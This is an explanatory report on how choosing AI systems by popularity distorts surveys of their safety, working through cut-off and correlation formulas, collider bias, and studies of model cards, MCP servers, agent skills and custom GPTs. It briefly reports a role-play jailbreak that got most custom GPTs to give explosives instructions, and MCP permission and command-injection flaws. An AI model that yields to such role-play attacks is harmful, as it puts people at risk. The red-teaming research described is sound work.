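Search counts for a product's name can be too high or too low. Some searches for "Gemini" are about the star sign rather than Google's AI, and excluding them requires a judgement about which longer phrases to count. Google's figures are also a poor measure of use in mainland China, where the government blocks Google. Using each product's best month, the figure the AI Agent Index reports for Claude Code, favours products with a dramatic launch over those with steady use.

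### Revenue and valuation

Revenue shows that somebody paid, which is harder to fake than a click. But companies normally report it for the whole business or a large division, so it seldom describes a single AI system. When a customer pays one price for an office suite that includes an AI agent, even the seller has no obvious way to decide how much of the money came from the agent. Revenue also depends on price. An agent with 1,000 business customers who each pay $1,000 a month brings in as much as one with 50,000 customers who each pay $20 a month.

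A company can also make its revenue look larger without gaining users. It might multiply its best month by twelve and call the result annual revenue, or count the full price of sales through a partner when it keeps only part of the money.

Valuation is a less direct measure of use, because it describes only the developer and reflects what investors expect it to earn in future. Alibaba's valuation also includes its very large online shopping business. Investors who pay a high price for a small stake raise the valuation of the whole company, even if its products have gained no users.

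Free and open systems can be missing from these measures. Someone who downloads a Qwen model and runs it on their own computer doesn't have to pay Alibaba, so the model's hundreds of millions of downloads may add little to revenue. If a volunteer or a university releases an equally popular model, there may be no revenue or company valuation to report. A sample selected by revenue to answer the per-user question would leave out much of the use of free systems.

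### How far the measures disagree

These differences matter partly because the measures can rank systems quite differently. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared downloads with likes, Hugging Face's nearest equivalent to stars, for 66,909 models. They found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Likes hardly rank most models on the site at all, since 93% of the 967,002 models that were old and large enough for the study had fewer than two likes and were excluded.

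The choice of measure also changes which kinds of model a study includes. Quantized models are compressed versions that need less memory. Wu and colleagues found that these made up 14.7% of popular models and 31.1% of unpopular ones when they measured popularity by likes, but the two shares were almost the same when they used downloads. They suggest that people may download the compressed version without liking it separately from the original. A safety study that chose popular models by likes would therefore include a smaller share of quantized models than a study of all models, and could miss any faults that compression causes.

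*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) listed the ten most-downloaded and ten most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face on 30 September 2025. Only three models were on both lists. The table shows five of the 17 models on the two lists.

| Model | Downloads in 30 days | Likes | Top ten for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.6 million | 2,958 | Both |
| OPT-125M | 8.1 million | 218 | Downloads |
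| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.1 million | 311 | Downloads |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.6 million | 3,912 | Likes |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 2.1 million | 6,332 | Likes |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so its first place in downloads is unlikely to reflect millions of people choosing to talk to it. Four of the ten most-downloaded models were from Alibaba's Qwen series, compared with none of the ten most-liked. A researcher who tested the top ten by likes would have learned nothing directly about Alibaba's own releases. The most-liked models were still heavily downloaded, each more than 1.8 million times. But this may be because Sayed and Schuldt ranked by likes only among heavily downloaded models, in which case lists drawn from the whole site might overlap even less.

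Ordinary software shows the same pattern. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2019) examined 175,774 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Of the 1,000 packages that the most other packages depended on, 601 were also in the top 1,000 by stars on npm, but only 166 were in the top 1,000 by number of people following the project on GitHub. Only 51 packages were in the top 1,000 on all six measures studied. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* found closer agreement in a restricted set of npm libraries, with a correlation of 0.68 between stars and the number of projects using a library. Stars may therefore work fairly well for comparing similar projects, even if they work poorly across a whole registry.

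Researchers can't always use the same measure of popularity across marketplaces. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied skills from two marketplaces, one that displays stars and another, ClawHub, that displays downloads, so any analysis by popularity had to treat them separately. Using stars for both would not have helped much, because *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment.

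### Selecting on a faulty measure

Measurement error adds to the sampling problem in the invented case of 1,000 systems. There, a sample of the 20 truly popular systems gave a testing rate of 80%, compared with the correct figures of 74% per user and 21.2% per system. Suppose automated builds push five little-used systems into the top 20 by downloads, displacing five popular ones. If both groups of five have typical testing rates, the new sample contains 13 tested systems, or 65%. This is nine points below the correct per-user figure, whereas the original sample was six points above it. If the popular systems have equal use, the new sample covers only about 68% of all use instead of 90%.

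The per-system error falls from about 59 points to 44 only because the two errors happen to be in opposite directions. With a different measure, they could add together. Suppose that a ranking by company value brings in five little-used products from rich companies that test everything they release. The sample then has 17 tested systems, or 85%, which is 11 points too high as an estimate for users and 64 points too high as an estimate for systems. Weighting each system by its recorded popularity would not reliably correct either sample, because the weights would come from the same faulty measure.

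## How to calculate the distortion

In the invented example with 1,000 systems, a study of the 20 most popular ones overstated the per-system testing rate by almost 59 percentage points. A short formula gives this error, and it also works for real data when researchers know something about the systems they left out.

### The cut-off formula

Suppose a study covers every system above a popularity threshold and none below it. Let S be the share of studied systems that have some property, L the share of left-out systems that have it, and W the share of all systems that the study leaves out. The true rate is the average of S and L, weighted by the size of each group:

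true rate = (1 − W) × S + W × L

The study reports S. Subtracting the true rate from S gives the error:

error = S − (1 − W) × S − W × L = W × (S − L)

The error is therefore the share of systems left out times the difference between the two rates. In the invented case, the share left out (W) is 0.98 and the rates are 80% and 20%, so the error is 0.98 × 60, or 58.8 percentage points. If the two groups had the same rate, the error would be zero however many systems the study left out.

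The formula also works for the per-user question if W, S and L are all shares of use, with W the share that the study leaves out. In the invented case, the distortion is then 0.10 × 60, or 6 points, which is why the same 20 systems gave a good estimate for users and a very bad one for systems.

Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, used the formula to estimate how the results of a US telephone health survey would change if it moved online and reached only internet users. Of the adults surveyed, 15.0% had not used the internet in the past 30 days. Among internet users, 14.8% had fair or poor health, compared with 38.2% of the others, so an online survey would understate the rate by 0.15 × (38.2 − 14.8), or 3.5 percentage points. It would also understate smoking by 0.7 points but overstate binge drinking by 1.4 points, even though it would leave out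 the same people each time.

Leaving out a large group doesn't always cause a large error. About half of the people aged 75 or over were not internet users, yet the error for smoking in this age group was only 1.3 points, because few people in either half smoked. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) therefore treats this kind of error as varying between survey questions. For the same reason, a single correction for "popularity bias" in AI surveys would make no sense.

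A study of popular systems contains no information about L. In the invented case, the researcher knows that 16 of the 20 popular systems were tested for safety. Any number of the other 980 could have been tested, from none to all, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%.

### A measured case

The missing rates come from *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026), which examined GitHub repositories where AI coding agents had worked. It sampled from an existing dataset of 116,211 repositories, each with at least one pull request (a proposed change to the code) that an agent had created by 30 July 2025. The study divided the repositories into four strata by number of stars, selected all of the most popular stratum and 1,000 from each of the others, and copied the selected repositories in August 2026.

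| Stars | Repositories | Selected | Copied | With at least one practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2,807 | 2,807 | 2,732 | 65.3% |
| 10 to 100 | 3,665 | 1,000 | 965 | 46.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 15,941 | 1,000 | 882 | 33.7% |
| None | 93,798 | 1,000 | 856 | 17.4% |

The most popular stratum contains only 2.4% of the repositories, while 80.7% have no stars at all.

The practices in the last column come from earlier work by Díaz and others, who recommend eight ways for a team to manage the work of its agents. One, running several agents in parallel on the same task, leaves no lasting trace in a repository, so the researchers looked for the other seven, mostly with programs that search for files with particular names. The table shows the five practices that count towards the overall rate.

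| Practice | Evidence in the repository | More than 100 stars | No stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for agents | Files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | 51.2% | 12.6% |
| Evidence for changes | A template for describing a pull request | 32.5% | 5.3% |
| Limits on autonomy | A file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code | 22.4% | 2.6% |
| Checkable specifications | Requirements in a form that software can test | 6.8% | 1.3% |
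| Shared knowledge | Records of past decisions | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The sixth practice is writing standing rules for agents, which the researchers detected by searching instruction files for words such as "must" and "never". They reported it separately because it can't be detected in a repository without an instruction file. The seventh is having agents stop and ask a human to choose between options. The dataset has the comments needed to detect this only for the most popular stratum, and the program found 26 of the 53 consultations that human readers had confirmed (49%). The researchers dropped the practice because they had decided in advance to do so if the program found fewer than 70%.

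These practices relate to safety but don't measure it. A file that assigns reviewers could help a team catch a dangerous change by an agent, but its presence doesn't show that anyone reviews carefully. An instruction file might contain only rules for naming variables. Díaz and colleagues read the instruction files of 150 repositories and found that only 13% to 27%, depending on the stratum, distinguished between what an agent may do alone and what needs human approval. The most popular stratum and the one below it shared the lowest rate, although samples of 30 to 60 repositories are too small to rank the strata.

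The files may also have been added after the work they are supposed to govern. In the most popular stratum, 61.2% of the agents' pull requests were in repositories that had at least one of the five practices by August 2026, but only 43.5% were in repositories that had one when the agent created the pull request. The study did not measure outcomes, such as faults or security incidents, so it provides no evidence that the practices work.

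### Reweighting the four strata

To estimate the rate for all 116,211 repositories, Díaz and colleagues multiplied each stratum's rate by the number of repositories in that stratum, added the results, and divided by the total. In symbols, with N for the size of a stratum and p for its rate:

overall rate = sum of (N × p) ÷ sum of N

Each product is an estimate of how many repositories in the stratum have at least one practice:

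| Stars | Calculation | Repositories with a practice |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2,807 × 0.653 | 1,833 |
| 10 to 100 | 3,665 × 0.464 | 1,701 |
| 1 to 9 | 15,941 × 0.337 | 5,372 |
| None | 93,798 × 0.174 | 16,321 |
| All | | 25,227 |

Dividing 25,227 by 116,211 gives 21.7%. Pooling the 5,435 copied repositories without weighting them would have given about 49%, because half of them come from the most popular stratum. A sample that includes obscure repositories therefore still has to weight each repository by the number it represents. At the selection stage, a repository with no stars represents about 94 others like it, while one with more than 100 stars represents only itself.

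A study of only the most popular stratum would have reported 65.3%, which is three times the overall rate and 43.6 percentage points above it. The cut-off formula gives the same error. The other three strata contain 97.6% of the repositories, and 20.6% of those have a practice, which is 44.7 points below the rate in the most popular stratum. The error is therefore 0.976 × 44.7, or 43.6 points. Díaz and colleagues point out that software researchers usually keep only repositories with more than 100 stars, so this is a realistic mistake.

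Lowering the threshold helps less than one might expect:

| Repositories studied | Share left out | Rate among studied | Rate among left out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 stars | 97.6% | 65.3% | 20.6% | 43.6 points |
| At least 10 stars | 94.4% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 32.9 points |
| At least 1 star | 80.7% | 39.7% | 17.4% | 18.0 points |

A researcher who set the threshold at one star would have to examine 22,413 repositories, eight times as many as in the top stratum, and would still report nearly twice the true rate.

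Chance in the selection of repositories can't explain errors of this size, since it adds only about two points either way to the 21.7%. Because many repositories with no stars may be abandoned experiments that nobody would want to include, Díaz and colleagues repeated the calculation without the 47.4% of repositories that had exactly one pull request from an agent. The overall rate rose to 27.9% and the rate in the most popular stratum rose to 73.4%, so the gap between them grew slightly, to 45.5 points.

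Nobody can fully correct the other problems that affect the estimates. The frame contains only projects that used agents before August 2025. These early adopters may also have adopted the practices early, so 21.7% may be too high for all projects that use agents today. It would also be too high if the selected repositories that had vanished by August 2026 were less likely to have had the practices. But it could be too low because the programs recognise only standard file names, so they miss teams that keep the same instructions under another name.

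Measurement error can also cause part of the difference between popular and obscure projects. Among repositories with instruction files, the program found standing rules in 90.9% of the most popular stratum and 74.1% of those with no stars. But it recognised only English words, so it counted a file with rules in Japanese as having none. When the researchers excluded repositories whose files the program could not read, the rates became 92.0% and 82.5%, and the gap shrank from 16.8 points to 9.5. Using the original rates in the cut-off formula would therefore have overstated the effect of popularity.

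The remaining difference may reflect whether projects have teams more than how careful their developers are. A file that assigns reviewers is 8.7 times as common in the most popular stratum as among repositories with no stars, and a pull-request template is 6.2 times as common, but instruction files for agents are only 4.1 times as common. The first two are of little use to someone who works alone, so Díaz and colleagues suggest that stars partly indicate whether a project has a team, though they had no measure of team size to test this. The error in the overall rate is the same whatever the cause, but a lone developer without a reviewer file has not necessarily been careless.

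### Error as a correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a more general formula, which works for any way of choosing a sample, with or without a cut-off:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much the property varies across the population, and for a yes-or-no property with true rate p it equals √(p × (1 − p)). The correlation ρ measures how closely being in the sample is associated with having the property, across the whole population. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if systems with the property are more likely to be in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was selected.

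For the study of repositories, everything except ρ is already known, if the 65.3% found in the copied repositories holds for the whole top stratum:

1. The top stratum is 2,807 of 116,211 repositories. The ratio (1 − f) ÷ f is the number left out divided by the number included, or 113,404 ÷ 2,807, which is 40.4. Its square root is 6.36.
2. The true rate is 0.217, so σ is the square root of 0.217 × 0.783, which is 0.412.
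3. The error is 0.436. Dividing it by 6.36 × 0.412 gives a correlation of 0.166, or about 0.17.

The repository counts confirm this. Of the 25,227 repositories with at least one practice, 7.3% are in the top stratum, compared with 1.1% of the 90,984 with none. Meng shows that for yes-or-no properties, ρ equals the difference between these shares, 0.062, multiplied by √(p(1 − p) ÷ (f(1 − f))), which is 2.69 here. So ρ is again about 0.17.

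A correlation of 0.17, which many researchers would call weak, produces an error of 44 points because the study leaves out 40 repositories for every one it includes, and the formula multiplies the correlation by the square root of that ratio. The correlation could not have exceeded 0.30, its value if every repository in the top stratum had a practice and the overall rate were still 21.7%.

Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate on average. A random sample of n systems has an expected squared error of roughly σ² ÷ n. Setting this equal to the popular sample's squared error (0.190), with σ² = 0.170, gives n = 0.170 ÷ 0.190, or 0.9. The 2,807 popular repositories are therefore about as useful for estimating the overall rate as one repository picked at random.

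A researcher who examined one random repository would report either 0% or 100%. About 78% of the time the report would be 0%, which is 21.7 points too low. Otherwise it would be 100%, which is 78.3 points too high. The square root of the average squared error is 41 points, slightly better than the popular sample's 44. A random sample of 100 repositories would typically be wrong by about 4 points.

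The popular sample is still useful evidence about popular repositories, but its size can make people too confident in what it suggests about repositories overall. The usual formula for a margin of error, applied to 2,732 repositories, gives 65.3% plus or minus 1.8 points, and the true overall rate is far outside that range. Collecting more data in the same way would narrow the range without moving it closer to the true rate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. In one of Meng's examples, polls before the 2016 US presidential election collect answers from about 2.3 million people in total, or 1% of eligible voters. If Donald Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to respond, with a correlation of −0.005 between supporting him and responding, those answers would estimate his support about as accurately as 400 answers from a true random sample.

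Like the cut-off formula, the identity is hard to apply in practice when the only data are from the selected systems. Meng and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) both explain that such a sample can't show on its own how selection relates to the property. Díaz and colleagues made the calculation possible by also sampling the unpopular repositories.

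Without such data, researchers can still try plausible correlations, which Meng suggests taking from similar studies. Suppose a survey covers the 30 most popular of 600 AI products and finds that half have published a safety policy. Solving the identity for the true rate among all 600 gives 39% if the correlation is 0.05, 30% if it is 0.10, and 20% if it is 0.17. Reporting this range would be much more informative than only warning readers about possible bias.

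However, borrowing a correlation from a different population is risky. Suppose a million more repositories with no stars joined the 116,211, and 17.4% of them had a practice. The popular sample's error would rise from 44 points to 47, but the correlation would fall from 0.17 to 0.06 because popular repositories would be a much smaller share of the total. A smaller correlation in another study therefore doesn't show that its sample is better. When a simple threshold determines the sample, it is usually easier to guess a range for the rate among the systems left out and use the cut-off formula.

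*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to an analysis of COVID-19 vaccination surveys, objects that Meng's framework doesn't account for survey errors other than sampling bias. If respondents give false answers, a correlation calculated from the total error will include the effect of those answers. The same problem arises with repositories if the file searches miss more in some strata than in others. The response also argues that the correlation doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. A study of popular systems could overestimate by 44 points every year and still measure the yearly change correctly.

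### How selection creates false relationships

Researchers may also want to know whether more capable systems are less safe. A sample chosen by popularity can lead them to the wrong conclusion about this, even if they don't use it to estimate an overall rate.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, and two fair coin flips decide whether each one is capable and whether it is safe. On average, 250 systems are both, 250 are only capable, 250 are only safe and 250 are neither. Capability and safety are unrelated, since half of the capable systems are safe and so are half of the incapable ones. Now suppose that a system becomes popular if it is capable, safe or both. The 250 systems that are neither drop out of sight, and 750 remain:

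| Popular systems | Safe | Unsafe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Incapable | 250 | 0 | 100% |

A researcher who studied all 750 popular systems would find that every incapable system is safe but only half of the capable ones are. The correlation between capability and safety in this sample is −0.5. It arises because an incapable system could become popular only by being safe, so the sample excludes systems that are both incapable and unsafe. It doesn't show that developers sacrifice safety to make systems more capable. The researcher couldn't fix this by adding popular systems, because the sample already contains all of them.

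Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence, as capability and safety influence popularity here. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the bias with a bell that rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. Someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows the other is heads, although neither coin affects the other.

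They also found a possible real case in a long-running study of families in south-west England. Among 7,046 mothers, a genetic score for the tendency to smoke was almost unrelated to having a university degree. But in a smaller group of 791, chosen because they had DNA samples from several points in time, mothers with a higher score had noticeably higher odds of having a degree. Mothers in the smaller group were less likely to have smoked and more likely to have degrees, so selection could have produced this relationship. The statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, though, and it could also be due to chance.

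The coin example is extreme because one good quality guarantees popularity. In simulations by Munafò and colleagues, weak selection usually created false relationships too small to detect, while strong selection created obvious ones. The direction can change too. The next table keeps the same 1,000 systems but varies the chance that a system becomes popular:

| Chance with neither quality | Chance with one | Chance with both | Safe among popular incapable systems | Safe among popular capable systems |
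|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 67% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% | 67% | 75% |

In the third row, each quality doubles a system's chances of becoming popular, and no false relationship appears between the two qualities, although the popular sample still overstates how many systems are safe. In the last row, having both qualities gives a system an extra advantage, and capable systems falsely appear safer than incapable ones. To predict which of these errors they face, researchers would need to know how systems become popular, and they rarely know this.

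Written selection criteria can cause the same distortion as choosing by popularity. In the AI Agent Index, an agent that attracts little attention and comes from a company worth less than $1 billion can qualify only if its developer belongs to a named group, such as the signatories of safety commitments. Smaller companies in the index could therefore look more committed to safety than large ones, even if company size and commitment to safety were unrelated across the industry.

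## Whether popular systems have better safety practices

Surveys of popular AI systems usually leave out nearly all the others, so the size and direction of their error depend mostly on how the two groups differ. The difference was very large for the files that Díaz and colleagues looked for in GitHub repositories. Other researchers have compared popular and obscure AI systems on documentation, security flaws and compliance with a platform's rules. Popular models have clearly better documentation. The differences in security flaws are mostly small, and popular systems do worse in some comparisons.

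### Documentation

Developers on Hugging Face can describe a model in a model card, a page with sections on topics such as training, test results and limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these models received 90.5% of all downloads. The 43% measures how common cards are per system, and the 90.5% is a rough measure of how common they are per user.

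Cards for the most-downloaded models were also more complete:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

The gap shrinks quickly as the list gets longer. Among the 1,000 most-downloaded models with cards, 22.1% had a limitations section, which is less than five points above the rate for all cards. But most models on the site had no card, so only about 7.5% of all models had a card with a limitations section.

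A limitations section is also weak evidence that anyone has tested the model, because a developer can write a disclaimer without running any tests. In the top 100 cards, 89.2% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production use, compared with 11.6% of the sections in all cards.

Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in February 2026, using many more features of each model. They filtered the site's 2.67 million models down to 66,909, ranked these by downloads, and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, leaving out the models in between to make the two groups more distinct. They then repeated the comparison using likes. They recorded 31 features for each model: 14 described its documentation, and the other 17 described its files, technical labels and use of the site's functions.

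Popular models differed from unpopular ones most consistently in their documentation. They had longer model cards, more code examples, and more links to papers and GitHub, whichever measure of popularity the researchers used. Ranked by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. Ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240.

These differences are real, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Wu and colleagues measured the difference in card length with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random popular model has the longer card minus the chance that a random unpopular one does. It was 0.296 when popularity was measured by downloads, which means the popular model has the longer card in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. This was the largest difference for any feature, but it is small by the usual convention.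 A statistical model that combined 26 of the features did better, correctly identifying the popular model in about 86% of pairs.

The gaps would probably be wider if the study included the least popular models, because even its "unpopular" models had at least two likes. Its top group is also broad, with 6,690 models, whereas Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 with everything else.

Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but they read no unpopular cards for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether popular cards discuss risks more often. The feature closest to a safety practice is the use of SafeTensors, a file format that prevents a model's files from running hidden code when someone loads them. SafeTensors was slightly more common among popular models when popularity was measured by downloads, but the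 difference was negligible when it was measured by likes. Its use varied less with popularity than card length did.

Documentation may also make models more popular. To test this, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards, averaging almost 600 words, for 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card or a very short one. They uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after. The controls were 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no clear change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the controls' 2.4%.

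Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but they uploaded the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks also included the holiday. The evidence that a card raises downloads is therefore mixed. If cards do raise downloads, a researcher who selects models by downloads will find good documentation partly because it helped those models get selected. This can't explain much of the gap, though, because download counts range from zero to many millions, and a rise of 29% would seldom lift an obscure model into the top 100.

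### Flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An agent might use one to search a company's database or send a message. Anyone can publish a server in the official public registry. A server's code often runs with access to the user's passwords and files, so a flaw can be serious.

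Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, grouped into eight classes, four of them high-severity. It found at least one high-severity pattern in 1,599 servers, or 11.1% of those scanned. Most of these 1,599 servers had settings that could let strangers on a network use them without logging in.

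The rank correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008, which is practically zero. If popular servers were much safer, findings would have fallen as stars rose. Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars. In the top tenth, 7.5% of servers had a high-severity finding, the lowest rate of any group. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second tenth from the bottom, and it rose again in the eighth and ninth tenths before dropping in the top tenth.

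Kraishan suggests that servers in the second tenth may be visible enough for people to install but not for anyone to review. The star counts make this unlikely. Kraishan reports 7,156 servers with no stars, about half the number scanned, so every server in the lowest two tenths should have none. Something other than popularity, perhaps the order of the list, must have determined which of these servers went into which tenth. The peak may reflect something about those particular servers, but it isn't evidence about the effect of having a few stars.

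A researcher who scanned only the most popular tenth of MCP servers would report a rate of 7.5%, compared with 11.5% among the other nine-tenths. The cut-off formula gives an error of 0.9 × (7.5 − 11.5), or −3.6 percentage points. The popular sample would make MCP servers look somewhat safer than they are, but the error is about a twelfth of the one for the GitHub repositories.

Another calculation in the same census makes popularity look more protective. Kraishan estimated how the odds of a high-severity finding (the chance of having one divided by the chance of having none) change with stars, holding constant the amount of code, the age of the repository and three other characteristics. The odds ratio was 0.78 for each one-unit increase in ln(stars + 1). Going from no stars to 1,000 raises ln(stars + 1) by 6.9, so a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth (0.78^6.9 ≈ 0.18) of the estimated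 odds of a server with no stars and the same five characteristics.

However, popular servers also tend to have more code, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of files multiplies the odds of a finding by 1.94. By these estimates, a server with 1,000 stars and 40 files (the most Kraishan collected from any repository) has about the same odds of a finding as a server of the same age with no stars and two files. The benefit of popularity and the disadvantage of size largely cancel out, which is why the raw correlation is close to zero.

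The adjusted figure is the right one for choosing between two similar servers, but the raw figures are right for correcting a survey, because a sample of popular servers includes all their code. Part of the effect of code size may come from the scanner, which has more chances to raise a false alarm when it reads more files.

False alarms were common. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything, and judged 165 (56%) to be real. The scanner's precision, meaning the share of its findings that were real, was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, 71% for access without a login, and only 17% for command injection, where an attacker can insert their own instructions into a command that the server runs. Pattern matching can detect a missing version number, but it can't easily determine whether text from a user ever reaches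 a command.

Multiplying each class's rate by its precision reduces the overall high-severity rate from 11.1% to about 7.6%. This is not comparable with the 7.5% for the most popular tenth of servers, which is uncorrected. Kraishan did not measure precision separately for popular and obscure servers. If false alarms are more common in one group, the true difference between them could be larger or smaller than four points. The labels also come from one person, so Kraishan could not check how often a second reader would have agreed.

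*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined whether 6,137 MCP servers check the caller's permission every time an agent uses one of their tools, as a secure server does. Many check once and reuse the result, so an attacker's agent can later act with the permission that a legitimate user gave. Some never check.

| GitHub stars | Servers that check every use |
|---|---|
| 0–50 | 48.1% |
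| 50–100 | 39.2% |
| 100–500 | 45.8% |
| 500–1,000 | 50.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 34.8% |

The most popular servers did worst, but the percentages imply there were only about 66 of them, so chance could move their figure by more than 11 points either way. The larger group with 50 to 100 stars, about 316 servers, also did worse than the least popular group. This is reasonable evidence that popular servers are no better at checking permissions, and weaker evidence that they are worse.

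### Flaws in agent skills and custom GPTs

Within the same set of systems, the more popular ones can have more of one kind of danger and less of another. *Beyond Maliciousness* examined 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. It scored each skill separately for signs of malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill could do with the access it gets. A skill that can read passwords and send data over the internet has high exposure even if its author means well.

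| Band | Malicious signs, skillsmp | Malicious signs, ClawHub | Exposure, skillsmp | Exposure, ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5.8% | 4.6% | 35.5% | 62.4% |
| Middle | 7.4% | 2.9% | 38.0% | 68.5% |
| Most popular | 6.6% | 2.0% | 42.6% | 69.6% |

Signs of malice fell with popularity on ClawHub but showed no trend on skillsmp. Exposure rose with popularity on both, probably because widely used skills do more and so need more access. A survey of popular skills could therefore slightly underestimate the risk from malicious authors and slightly overestimate how much skills can access.

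The researchers left out the most popular skills, which others already examine closely, and the skills that nobody uses. The difference between those two groups might be larger than the differences the researchers measured. Language models judged the skills, and when the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict. Errors of this kind could obscure a difference as small as the one on ClawHub.

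Two studies tested custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and share in OpenAI's store. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues drew a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and could still reach 14,904 of those sampled. Their counts for each category add up to about 4,650 GPTs with attack results. They tried seven attacks, such as asking for instructions for explosives as part of a role-play, and ranked the GPTs by a score that combined conversations, ratings and reviews.

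Less popular and middle-ranked GPTs were generally somewhat more vulnerable, but the top-ranked ones also failed most of the tests. Some attacks worked on too many GPTs for the popularity groups to differ much. The role-play attack, for example, worked on 96.5% of the GPTs tested. Even if every GPT that resisted it had been in the most popular 35%, the attack would still have worked on 90% of that group. A researcher who tested only popular GPTs would have reached nearly the same conclusion about this attack as one who tested a random sample.

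Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested whether 782 custom GPTs obeyed OpenAI's usage policies. They found the GPTs by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and sent each one five direct requests to break a rule. Of the GPTs tested, 58.7% broke a rule at least once. GPTs with more chats were very slightly more likely to comply (rank correlation 0.072), but the relationship was not statistically significant in two of the four tests.

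A GPT's subject mattered far more than its popularity. The violation rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Rodriguez and colleagues combined the three subjects when they tested for an effect of popularity, so even the weak relationship they found could be due to some subjects attracting more users than others.

They also compared the custom GPTs with the underlying OpenAI models and concluded that most violations came from those models. This may best explain why popularity had a weak effect in both studies. A GPT with a million chats and one with ten can run on the same model and share its weaknesses. A model card, by contrast, depends on how much work its author puts into it. If this is right, popularity should matter least for flaws that many products inherit from the same supplier, and most for practices that each developer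 has to carry out separately. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

### The scrutiny effect

The studies of flaws so far all apply the same test to popular and obscure systems. Lists of known flaws are different, because somebody has to look for a flaw before it can be listed. The scrutiny effect is that popular systems have more known flaws partly because more people look for them. Suppose a popular agent has 10 flaws and its many users find eight, while an obscure agent has 20 flaws and its few users find two. A list would show four times as many flaws for the popular agent, although it actually has half as many.

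The way researchers search for known flaws can strengthen the effect. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a GitHub search for MCP servers that ranked the results by stars and kept 100. The researchers looked through these projects for security warnings and discussions, and also searched CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. This is a sensible way to find examples of how developers repair flaws, one of their aims. But a little-known server could enter the collection only if someone had already reported its flaw to the catalogue, so the numbers can't show whether popular servers have more vulnerabilities than others.

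Scrutiny can also make popular systems safer, since developers can fix flaws once they know about them. The same attention could lengthen the list of known flaws while reducing the number that remain. The low rate in Kraishan's top tenth is consistent with this explanation, but it could also arise because careful developers attract more users.

In AI, a scrutiny effect would be easiest to see in collections of incidents such as the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI that relies mainly on news reports. Well-known companies appear in it often. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents involving systems deployed by Tesla and 36 involving systems deployed by Facebook, each about 6% of the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies listed on US stock markets disclose to investors. OpenAI,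 which was not one of those companies, was linked to more incidents than any other company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

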